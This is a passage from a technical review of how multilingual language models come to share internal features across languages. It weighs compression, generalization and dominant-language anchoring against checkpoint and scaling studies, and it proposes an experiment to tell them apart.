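| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No detected translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
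| No detected bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only, as far as detected | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without translations, the smaller model lost 59% of its score and the larger one about 8%. With five examples in the prompt, the losses were 40% and 10%. The larger model seems to have learned how the languages correspond from weaker evidence, as the generalization explanation predicts. If limited capacity drove models to connect languages, the smaller model should have depended less on explicit translations.

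The pattern didn't hold for translation out of English when the models were given no examples. In that case, removing translations from the training data hurt only the larger model. These scores also depend on whether a model writes in the requested language at all. The filters missed some foreign text too, and the larger model may have learned more from it. That would still be a difference in how the models use the same data, but translation scores can't show whether the larger model shared more features.

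Larger models may also be trained on more text that links languages. Across the 44 languages that Briakou and colleagues studied, the number of passages containing translations for each language had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of passages in that language alone. A developer who trains a larger model on more Chinese text will therefore usually give it more English–Chinese translations.

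## When features merge during training

Researchers can measure how much languages share features in a finished model, but they need earlier versions to find out when the sharing began. Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at intervals during training. By running the same test on each checkpoint, researchers can see whether languages share features from the start or only later.

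The three explanations imply different timing. If limited capacity causes sharing, a model should begin with separate features for each language, while it has spare capacity, and merge them as capacity runs short. A small model should reach that point sooner than a large one trained on the same text. If sharing comes from learning abstract structure, it should grow as predictions improve and level off once the model has learned most of what the languages have in common. Under dominant-language anchoring, features for the most frequent language should form first and change little afterwards, while features for other languages move towards them.

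These predictions can be hard to tell apart because a checkpoint doesn't show how much room the model has left, and the model's predictions usually improve while that room is filling up. A gradual rise in sharing would therefore fit both of the first two explanations. Sharing that appeared very early, or only after the model's predictions had stopped improving, would better distinguish them. Dufter and Schütze saw a late rise in their larger BERT, but they had trained it for 100 passes over one short book.

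### Expert neurons for 200 concepts

Riemenschneider and Frank looked for merging in the BLOOM models, which were trained on text in 46 natural languages. They mainly studied the 560-million-parameter version and repeated the work on the 7.1-billion-parameter one. BLOOM has few public checkpoints, so they also trained a 257-million-parameter model on equal amounts of text in 16 languages and saved it much more often.

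They first tested how easily a classifier could identify a sentence's language from the model's internal state at one random token. After 1,000 training steps, the classifier did well at every layer of the smaller BLOOM model. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% at the first layer, rose over the next few layers, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. This suggests that the early and middle layors became less language-specific during training. But the classifier learned from only 80 sentences per language, so it may instead have struggled because the states now contained more information of other kinds.

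The second test used 200 concepts, each a word meaning such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each concept, the researchers collected English sentences with and without it and translated them by machine. They ranked the sentences by how strongly each one activated a given MLP neuron, and scored the neuron by its average precision. Suppose three of ten sentences mention earthquakes, and they rank first, second and fourth for a neuron. The precisions at those places are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92. The highest-scoring neurons are the "experts" on that concept in that language.

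In the smaller BLOOM model, any two languages eventually shared roughly 83 of their top 500 expert neurons. The model has around 100,000 neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. Names and numerals could explain some of the overlap, since a translated sentence about an earthquake often keeps the place name and the magnitude. But we would expect names and numerals to matter most in the first layers, and the overlap was concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

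The experts in different languages were only weakly aligned after 1,000 steps and much more strongly aligned after 100,000, about a sixth of the way through training. Later checkpoints were almost indistinguishable from each other. This is hard to reconcile with the compression explanation, because the remaining text should have put more pressure on the model's capacity and so increased alignment. A falling learning rate might have limited later changes, though.

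In the researchers' own model, languages from the same family had aligned with each other by step 512. Germanic and Romance languages aligned more closely with each other than with Bantu languages, although all three groups use the Latin alphabet. The model had no dominant language but showed the same general trends as BLOOM, so an anchor language doesn't seem necessary for features to merge.

Riemenschneider and Frank report the same trends in the 7.1-billion-parameter model, but they don't claim that it shares more than the smaller one or merges features sooner. Their method isn't well suited to that comparison, because they tested the larger model on only 100 concepts and its top 500 experts are about 0.1% of its neurons, compared with 0.5% in the smaller model. The same overlap would be stronger evidence of sharing in the larger model.

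### Spanish neurons and English text

To test what the experts do, Riemenschneider and Frank set the 500 experts on a concept to their typical values for sentences about it, then let the smaller BLOOM model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, experts identified from Spanish sentences mostly produced Spanish text, along with some English, Portuguese and Chinese. After 400,000 steps, they mostly produced English. For example, the experts on earthquakes produced an English report of strong earthquakes in Japan.

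Neurons identified in Spanish had therefore come to influence English output. This doesn't show that they began as English neurons, since English is also the model's default language.

Experts identified from Swahili sentences did not produce much Swahili at any checkpoint. If every language started with its own features, we might expect a Swahili phase like the Spanish one. Swahili words may have attached to existing features from the beginning, as anchoring predicts. The model may also have learned too little Swahili to write it unprompted.

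### Following features between checkpoints

Since a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, feature dictionaries should give a clearer picture. But if researchers train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they can't easily tell which entries correspond. A crosscoder avoids this problem by using one list of features for several checkpoints:

f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

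Here x_c is the model's activity at checkpoint c, and f lists how strongly each feature is active. E_c converts the activity at each checkpoint into contributions to f, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. D_c contains the direction of every feature at checkpoint c, and x̂_c is the reconstructed activity. Both b and b_c are adjustable offsets. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. A feature that forms late should have a very short direction at earlier checkpoints.

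*Crosscoding Through Time* applies this method to the middle layer of a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters at three checkpoints, after 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. For each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form, such as "is" after "the farmer". They then expressed each feature's three effects as proportions of their total.

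| Feature | Languages | 6 billion tokens | 55 billion | 341 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| The word "that" | English | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Plural nouns | Six, including Arabic and Hindi | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Relative pronouns | Five, including Arabic | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Names | Six, including Arabic and Hindi | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The researchers conclude that single-language features consolidate into cross-lingual ones. The English features for main verbs and "that" became less important, while the cross-lingual feature for names became more important. But sharing doesn't always come late. The feature for relative pronouns was cross-lingual and important from the first of these checkpoints, and the one for plural nouns was cross-lingual and then became less important.

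The crosscoder also can't show an English feature gradually becoming active in French. It calculates each feature's strength from all the checkpoints together, so a feature responds to the same languages throughout. It can show a single-language feature fading while a cross-lingual one grows. That could be the result of merging, or the model could have learned a new feature that made the old one unnecessary.

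The researchers also compared the ten most important features for each language. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese was moderate at 6 billion tokens, slightly lower at 55 billion and highest at 341 billion. Accuracy on the verb task was similar at the last two checkpoints, so the late rise probably doesn't come from learning the task better. The rise looks like the delayed merging we would expect from compression.

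However, the features behind the rise are not very convincing. At least seven of the features that matter mainly at the last checkpoint appear in both the English and French lists. Two respond to punctuation or brackets, and the annotators found no linguistic role for the other five. Hindi kept mostly separate features, and much of its overlap with other languages also came from punctuation. The researchers suggest Hindi stayed separate because its verbs agree in more complicated ways, or because it made up only about 2% of the training text, compared with 15% for French.

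### Connections that form early

BLOOM's checkpoints are too far apart to show when languages first connect. *Copy First, Translate Later* studies a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on nine languages, with English making up half of the text. The researchers saved the model more often, every 185 million tokens, and tested it on translating single words.

By 9.5 billion tokens of training, the model scored above 90% on subject–verb agreement in each of six European languages. But its usual translation mistake was copying a word from the prompt, which it did in up to 56% of answers. At around 11 billion training tokens, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations, and copying errors declined steadily after that.

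At that point, the model had trained on only about six tokens per parameter, compared with about 520 for Gemma 3 27B by the end of training, so it seems unlikely that the model had already run out of capacity. This is evidence that languages can start to connect because the model has learned more, even when capacity isn't short. But a model can translate without sharing features, as the experiments on copies of English showed, so we can't tell from translation alone when features merged.

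In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested for shared representations more directly in 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, another model with 1.7 billion parameters. For example, they averaged the model's internal states while it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages. They then inserted this average into the model while it was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. If the model answers "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must represent the concept in a form that works for French too.

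For most language pairs, this worked at least as well as ordinary translation at every stage of training. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared representations arise early, although languages with more training text fit them better. "Early" is imprecise here, because the 26 checkpoints cover 4 trillion tokens and are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. That gap is nearly three times what the smaller BLOOM model needed to reach almost its final alignment. EuroLLM's training text also included translations, which may have helped it connect the languages sooner.

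Little evidence suggests that languages move towards a dominant one later in training. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* estimated which language two models work in at different points in training. The estimates followed quite different paths in the two models and changed mostly in late layers. However, the first checkpoint came after about 210 billion tokens, when other languages could already have attached to English features.

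### Why some separation lasts

The results of Blum and colleagues seem to conflict with the merging in BLOOM, where languages started out more separate and came together later. When their small models separated the two invented languages early on, training for ten times as long didn't bring them together.

Part of the conflict comes from what counts as early. The smaller BLOOM model also reached nearly its final alignment in the first sixth of training. Both results are compatible with the idea that an initial period largely determines how much the languages will share, although BLOOM's languages still merged after a period of separation.

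The training data probably explain more of the difference. Blum and colleagues trained their models on the same facts repeatedly until the models recalled almost all of them in the original language. By then, there was almost no prediction error left to change the parameters, so separate representations could persist. BLOOM kept training on new text, so a neuron for earthquakes that worked in several languages could keep improving the model's predictions.

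The two studies also tested different kinds of knowledge. The word for "earthquake" appears in similar contexts in many languages, whereas most of the invented births and deaths appeared in only one language. A model could therefore merge its features for common concepts and still store particular facts separately. This would also fit the test results from real models, which transfer reasoning between languages better than they transfer facts.

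### Whether merging is a sign of limited capacity

Riemenschneider and Frank interpret their results as evidence for compression. But the results also fit the generalization explanation, because the researchers never varied a model's capacity while keeping its training text the same.

They also calculated the mutual information between languages, which measures how well the neurons' scores in one language predict their scores in another. It rose along with the overlap, and they treat it as a measure of compression. But it measures how similar the scores have become across languages, whether or not compression is the cause.

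Riemenschneider and Frank draw on a theory in which networks first fit their training data and then discard details that don't help with the task. Calling this "compression" adds to the confusion, because a network could do it even with plenty of spare capacity, as the generalization explanation implies.

Comparing the effects of training time and model size gives a better test. Longer training should increase sharing under both explanations, but larger models should share less under the compression explanation and more under the generalization explanation.

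BLOOM is well suited to this test because its different sizes were all trained on about 341 billion tokens of text. That is roughly 610 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 48 for the 7.1-billion-parameter model. In *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) compared five sizes using 100 Bible verses in several languages. They averaged each neuron's activity over a verse, then measured how much more similar the activity was for translations than for unrelated verses in different languages.

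This difference grew with training and with model size. The result is evidence against limited capacity as the main cause and suggests that size can increase sharing even when the amount of training text stays the same. But the training text probably included Bible translations, and larger models may have been better at recognising the verses. Zeng and colleagues compared overall neuron activity, which can become more similar even if no two languages use the same features.

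In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) found almost the opposite in the three smallest of these models. For each language, they identified the 50 dimensions that carried the most information about a grammatical property, such as whether a word is singular or plural, and measured how much these dimensions overlapped between languages. The 560-million-parameter model had the highest overlap for most of training, as one would expect from compression. Overlap increased steadily only in the largest of the three, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

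Some of the smallest model's lead in overlap comes from the method. The model has 1,024 dimensions, so two random sets of 50 would overlap by about 5%, compared with 2.4% in the largest model, which has 2,048. In each of the two smaller models, overlap fell almost to zero at one later checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models may be more likely to pass through poor solutions, but they acknowledge that the checkpoints could be faulty. A fault seems plausible, since performance in English fell too, and Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two checkpoints of the 560-million-parameter model as apparently corrupted.

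Even without these problems, the two studies could both be right. Wang and colleagues looked at grammar, while Zeng and colleagues compared whole verses, whose similarity depends more on meaning. Larger models may share more features for meaning without sharing more features for grammar. This would also fit the mixed results of Gidi and colleagues on verb agreement.

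## Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers can learn more about why sharing grows by training models that differ in one respect and checking the results against each explanation's predictions. Comparing more finished models is unlikely to show the cause, because their size, training text and vocabulary usually change together. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) already reports experiments with up to eight copies of English that varied the number of languages and the strength of weight decay. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) compares two model sizes without a dominant language.

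### Predictions for six changes

Each row of the table describes a test that changes one thing and gives the expected effect on the proportion of features that two languages share. The last column shows who has run part of that test, and on what.

| Change | Compression | Generalization | Anchoring | Partly tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same text | Falls, because duplicates fit | Rises, then levels off, because the model finds more common structure | Rises if there are more features to attach to, falls if there is room for separate ones | Zeng and colleagues, on Bible verses |
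| More languages, same parameters | Rises, because every set of duplicates takes up room | Rises, because shared features get examples from more languages | Little change, because each language attaches separately | Howe and Wingate, on copies of English |
| No dominant language | Little change, because there is as much to store | Little change, because the common structure is the same | Falls, because no language is far enough ahead | Harrasse and colleagues, at two sizes trained on different text |
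| Different dominant language | No change, because the room is the same | No change, for the same reason as above | Same amount, but features resemble the new language's | *Language Exposure Matters*, on performance |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises, because duplicates cost more | Rises a little, because simple rules win | Rises a little, because reuse is cheaper than building | Howe and Wingate, on many copies; Blum and colleagues, on facts |
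| Larger model with the same prediction error | Falls, because the larger model has more spare room | No change, because both models have learned equally much | Little change, if both know the dominant language equally well | Howe and Wingate, on numbers of copies, not sizes |

Almost any result from varying weight decay would fit all three explanations. Weight decay also has more than one effect. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, strong weight decay reduced superposition, so the network stored fewer features. If sharing rose with stronger weight decay, the cause could therefore be a shortage of room for features or a preference for simple rules.

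Adding languages doesn't separate compression from generalization either, because each new language takes up capacity and also provides examples. A filler language could separate them if it had its own tokens and plenty of structure, but as little as possible in common with the languages under study. If English and French shared more features after researchers added it, the shortage of capacity would be the likely cause. Random tokens wouldn't work as filler. When Howe and Wingate replaced the second copy of English with noise, the model learned English as efficiently as when it trained on English alone, whereas Russian text did compete for capacity.

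Changing the dominant language is informative only if researchers check which features the other languages come to resemble. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports a similar check on the words closest to a model's intermediate states. In LLM-jp, a model trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, these words were more often Japanese when producing Chinese and more often English when producing French. This suggests that the relatedness of languages matters, and that a model needn't have a single anchor language. But the closest words may not reliably show a model's working language, since the two methods compared in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* often disagree.

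Comparing models at equal prediction error is more useful. Researchers would stop training a large model early, when it predicts text only as well as a fully trained small one. They would need to match the error in each language, because a large model could equal a small one on average while being worse at Arabic. If the large model still shared more features across languages, that would count against the compression explanation, and the simplest form of generalization wouldn't explain it either. A better candidate would be the preference for simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues expect to strengthen with model size.

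Prediction error can't show directly how much room a model has left. Liu and colleagues found that error falls with width in real models roughly as their theory of superposition predicts. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements supporting the theory concern the final step, which turns internal states into words, and don't identify the cause in the rest of the network.

### The effect of size with and without a dominant language

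The most informative test combines two rows of the table. Researchers would train models of several sizes on the same amount of text, once with a dominant language and once with an equal mixture, and fit a line to each set:

sharing = a + b · log₃(parameters)

The slope b is the change in sharing each time the model triples in size. Compression predicts a slope of zero or below in both sets. Generalization predicts about the same positive slope in both. If anchoring makes sharing grow with size, the slope should be clearly steeper with a dominant language and close to zero without one.

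How an effect changes with model size matters more here than how large the effect is. If a dominant language raised sharing by ten percentage points in every model, anchoring would be a cause of sharing, but it wouldn't explain why larger models share more.

Schäfer and colleagues came closest to running this test. They used models of three sizes and both kinds of mixture, but mainly measured how well the models predicted text. For English and French, larger models benefited more from training on both languages in both mixtures, which favours the generalization explanation.

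Gaber and colleagues tested the case without a dominant language over a wider range, with models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text and controlled how often each appeared in either language. Then they fitted this equation:

accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times a fact appeared in languages A and B. The score is 100 × β_B/β_A, which is how much a mention in B helps accuracy in A, as a percentage of how much a mention in A helps. If 100 Arabic mentions of a fact raise accuracy in Arabic by 10 points, and 100 English mentions raise it by 1 point, the score is 10%. The score is a ratio, so it doesn't rise just because a larger model learns all facts better.

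| Training text, half in each language | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words replaced by English ones | 12.6% | 12.5% |

Small negative scores are noise around zero. For English and Arabic, the score rose with model size even though neither language was dominant, as the generalization explanation predicts. But the larger model also trained on roughly 20 times as much text, so size may not be the cause. Even at 7 billion parameters, learning a fact in one language helped very little in the other.

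In the last row, the researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This gave the models the links between the two vocabularies, and the larger model's advantage disappeared. Its extra size and text may have mainly helped it find some of those links. The larger model found none between the two copies of English, which is hard to explain if size makes models better at discovering common structure in general. English and Arabic had one joint vocabulary, so numerals and foreign names may have provided a starting point that the copies lacked.

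### Which language's features move

If French attaches to English features, the French features should move during training while the English ones stay roughly in place. If both languages contribute to a common feature, both should move. Suppose the English and French directions for smallness are 60 degrees apart at an early checkpoint and later merge. If the merged direction is 5 degrees from the old English direction and 55 degrees from the old French one, the French direction accounts for 55/60, or 92%, of the movement.

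A shared feature near the English direction would look like anchoring, but a jointly learned feature would also end up there if 90% of its examples were English. Compression could produce the same result, since moving the rarer language's features disturbs fewer predictions. Researchers therefore need to know where the English feature would have ended up if the model had been trained without French.

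Mukherjee and colleagues provide a template. They measured how far a second language shifts English concepts:

shift = d(English-only, bilingual) − average d(English-only, English-only with another seed)

The median shift in where two models placed the same concepts, averaged over the concepts, was 0.16 to 0.18 when both models were trained on the same amount of English. It was 0.32 to 0.53 when the English-only model was trained on twice as much English as the other. Researchers who don't match the amount of English could therefore mistake the effect of less English text for the influence of French.

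The next step would be to repeat the experiment with English making up 60%, 75% and 90% of the text instead of half. If anchoring is the explanation, English concepts should hardly shift as long as English makes up much more of the text than the other language. If joint learning is the explanation, the shift should grow steadily with the other language's share.

Many checkpoints would help, because a model's representations of different languages can also become less alike during training. When Gaber and colleagues gave both copies of every token the same starting values, the score for shared facts ended at 78.6%, but it approached 100% when they forced the values to stay equal. The model in *Copy First, Translate Later* would suit this test because it has 200 checkpoints and eight smaller languages that each supplied a sixteenth of the text.

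### Removing features tied to the dominant language

If French and Arabic are connected only through English, switching off English features should reduce how much the two languages share. But it is hard to decide which features count as English. Switching off every feature active in English text would also remove the features that all three languages share, so French and Arabic would lose their common features under any explanation.

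A fairer test would switch off only features that are active mainly in English or that mainly promote English words. Researchers would then check whether a concept transferred from a French prompt to an Arabic one still has the right effect. As a control, they would switch off the same number of equally active features tied to Chinese.

A large loss of sharing would be strong evidence that the model still depends on English. No loss would be harder to interpret, because French and Arabic could have attached to English features that later became independent of English. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model without English, but their model doesn't show what would happen in a larger one.

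### A feasible experiment

The following design would give both slopes and test most of the other predictions.

| Part of the design | Settings |
|---|---|
| Sizes | 50 million, 150 million, 450 million and 1.35 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary |
| Mixtures | Equal shares; 70% English; 70% Chinese |
| Number of languages | Four (English, Chinese, French, Arabic) or eight (plus German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi) |
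| Seeds | Three for each combination |
| Text | 27 billion tokens for every model |

This makes 72 models. The smallest would train on 540 tokens per parameter, close to the figure for Gemma 3 27B, and the largest on 20. Training them all would take about 600 days on one A100, a common AI chip, running at 40% of its top speed. Howe and Wingate's experiments used 2,000 to 2,500 A100-days, so a university group could train these models. Feature dictionaries would require more compute.

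The main measurement would be how much French and Arabic, which are never dominant and use different scripts, share features. In the four-language models, each makes up 25% of an equal mixture but only 10% of a mixture with a dominant language, and this difference could itself affect sharing. Researchers could correct for it by using a checkpoint from 40% of the way through an equal-mixture model's training, when it has been trained on as much French and Arabic as the other models are in total. This comparison is reasonably fair if the learning rate stays constant, as in Howe and Wingate's experiments. The result should hold for equal amounts of French and Arabic as well as for equal amounts of total text.

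The tests would need at least three training seeds for each mixture. *Language Exposure Matters* had only one run per mixture, so the researchers treat its results as a description of those runs, not as evidence that imbalance generally helps. The models wouldn't need to be tuned as chat assistants, because Gidi and colleagues found that this tuning didn't consistently change how similarly models handle verb agreement across languages.

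Before training, the researchers would choose a list of perhaps 1,000 concepts, grouped as concrete, abstract or grammatical, and have people write matching sentences in every language. A fixed list is the best way to tell merging from the addition of new abstract features. If a larger model uses one feature for "house" where a smaller one uses two, features for the same concept have merged. The main analysis should include only concepts that every model can use correctly in both languages.

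Since dictionary size affects overlap, each model needs two dictionaries, one with the same number of entries for every model and one that grows with the model's width. Both should train on equal text in each language and reconstruct the model's activity equally well. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes another option, a single dictionary for several language models. The overlap score should also subtract the baseline:

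sharing = (IoU for translations − IoU for unrelated texts) / (1 − IoU for unrelated texts)

In the earlier made-up example, 100 uninformative features raised the IoU from 0.25 to 0.43. This score would rise only from 0.18 to 0.21.

The experiment needs a causal check because a general similarity score can be high even when no features are shared, as it was for the separately trained models of Zhou and colleagues. Bogdanov and Huang also found that greater similarity didn't guarantee that features were interchangeable. Researchers would replace a concept in an Arabic prompt using features identified from French text, and divide the effect on the answer by the effect of using features identified from Arabic text. A result of 1 would mean the French features work as well as the Arabic ones. Brinkmann and colleagues have already changed a model's behaviour in several languages through shared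 grammatical features.

Structural priming provides a further check that doesn't require a dictionary. People who have just heard a passive sentence are more likely to use one, and this effect can work across languages. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) tests whether a sentence in one language makes the same structure more probable in another. If the dictionaries showed more shared grammar in larger models but priming grew no stronger, that would be a reason to doubt the dictionaries.

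### Results that would refute each explanation

The researchers should publish their criteria before training. A reasonable threshold for a meaningful slope is 0.02, which amounts to a rise of 0.06 across the whole range of sizes. If sharing doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 over that range, the slope would be about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval should lie entirely on one side of the threshold, both with each dictionary size and in the causal check.

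| Result | Explanation refuted as the cause of growth with size |
|---|---|
| Slope above 0.02 in the equal mixture, and larger models share at least as much at the same prediction error | Compression |
| Slope below 0.02 in the equal mixture, although larger models predict every language better | Generalization |
| Slope with a dominant language less than 0.02 above the slope without one | Anchoring |

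The condition about better predictions is needed because the generalization explanation implies more sharing only if the larger models have learned more. If the slope were steep with English as the dominant language but not with Chinese, the cause would be something about English, such as the words and spellings it shares with French. That result would also rule out anchoring as a general process.

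If neither mixture gave a slope above 0.02, the explanations would have no growth to account for in this range. The extra sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku would more likely come from its training data, or from something that happens only in much larger models.

### Mixed outcomes

The slope could be 0.03 in the equal mixture and 0.06 with a dominant language. About half of the growth would then depend on having a dominant language. That would be plausible because anchoring could create links between languages and generalization could use them.

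Different causes could also matter at different sizes, as Schäfer and colleagues suggest for their smallest and largest models. If sharing fell as models grew to 450 million parameters and then rose, a straight line fitted across all sizes might have a slope near zero and wrongly count against generalization. Researchers should therefore compare neighbouring sizes as well. They could add the filler language to the smallest and largest models. If limited capacity matters only in small models, the filler should increase sharing in the smallest models and have little effect in the largest.

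Sharing might also jump suddenly at some model size. Gaber and colleagues forced the two versions of each English token to have some of their numbers in common. With 20% in common, the score for shared facts was 8.6%, but with 50% it was 82.7%. If links between languages strengthen gradually as models grow, sharing could stay low over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. All four sizes might fall below that point, so a flat result up to 1.35 billion parameters wouldn't rule out growth in a model like Claude.

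The answer may also differ between kinds of concepts. Grammatical features could be shared at every size, while abstract ones appear and become shared only in larger models. Averaging the two groups would give a modest slope that describes neither, so the researchers should fit a separate slope for each kind of concept.

Harrasse and colleagues measured features while varying both size and dominance, but the two model sizes were trained on different text. No one seems to have announced an experiment that varies both and trains every size on the same text. Some of the models needed for one may already exist. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes 3-billion-parameter models trained with different shares of English, and others trained on 1,834 languages without any English. The study measured only performance, but training feature dictionaries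 on these models would test the effect of dominance at a larger size and take relatively few resources. Gaber and colleagues suggest a related test with models that read text as bytes, the basic units of computer storage. These models have no separate vocabulary for each language, but it is still unknown whether this helps them share facts between scripts.
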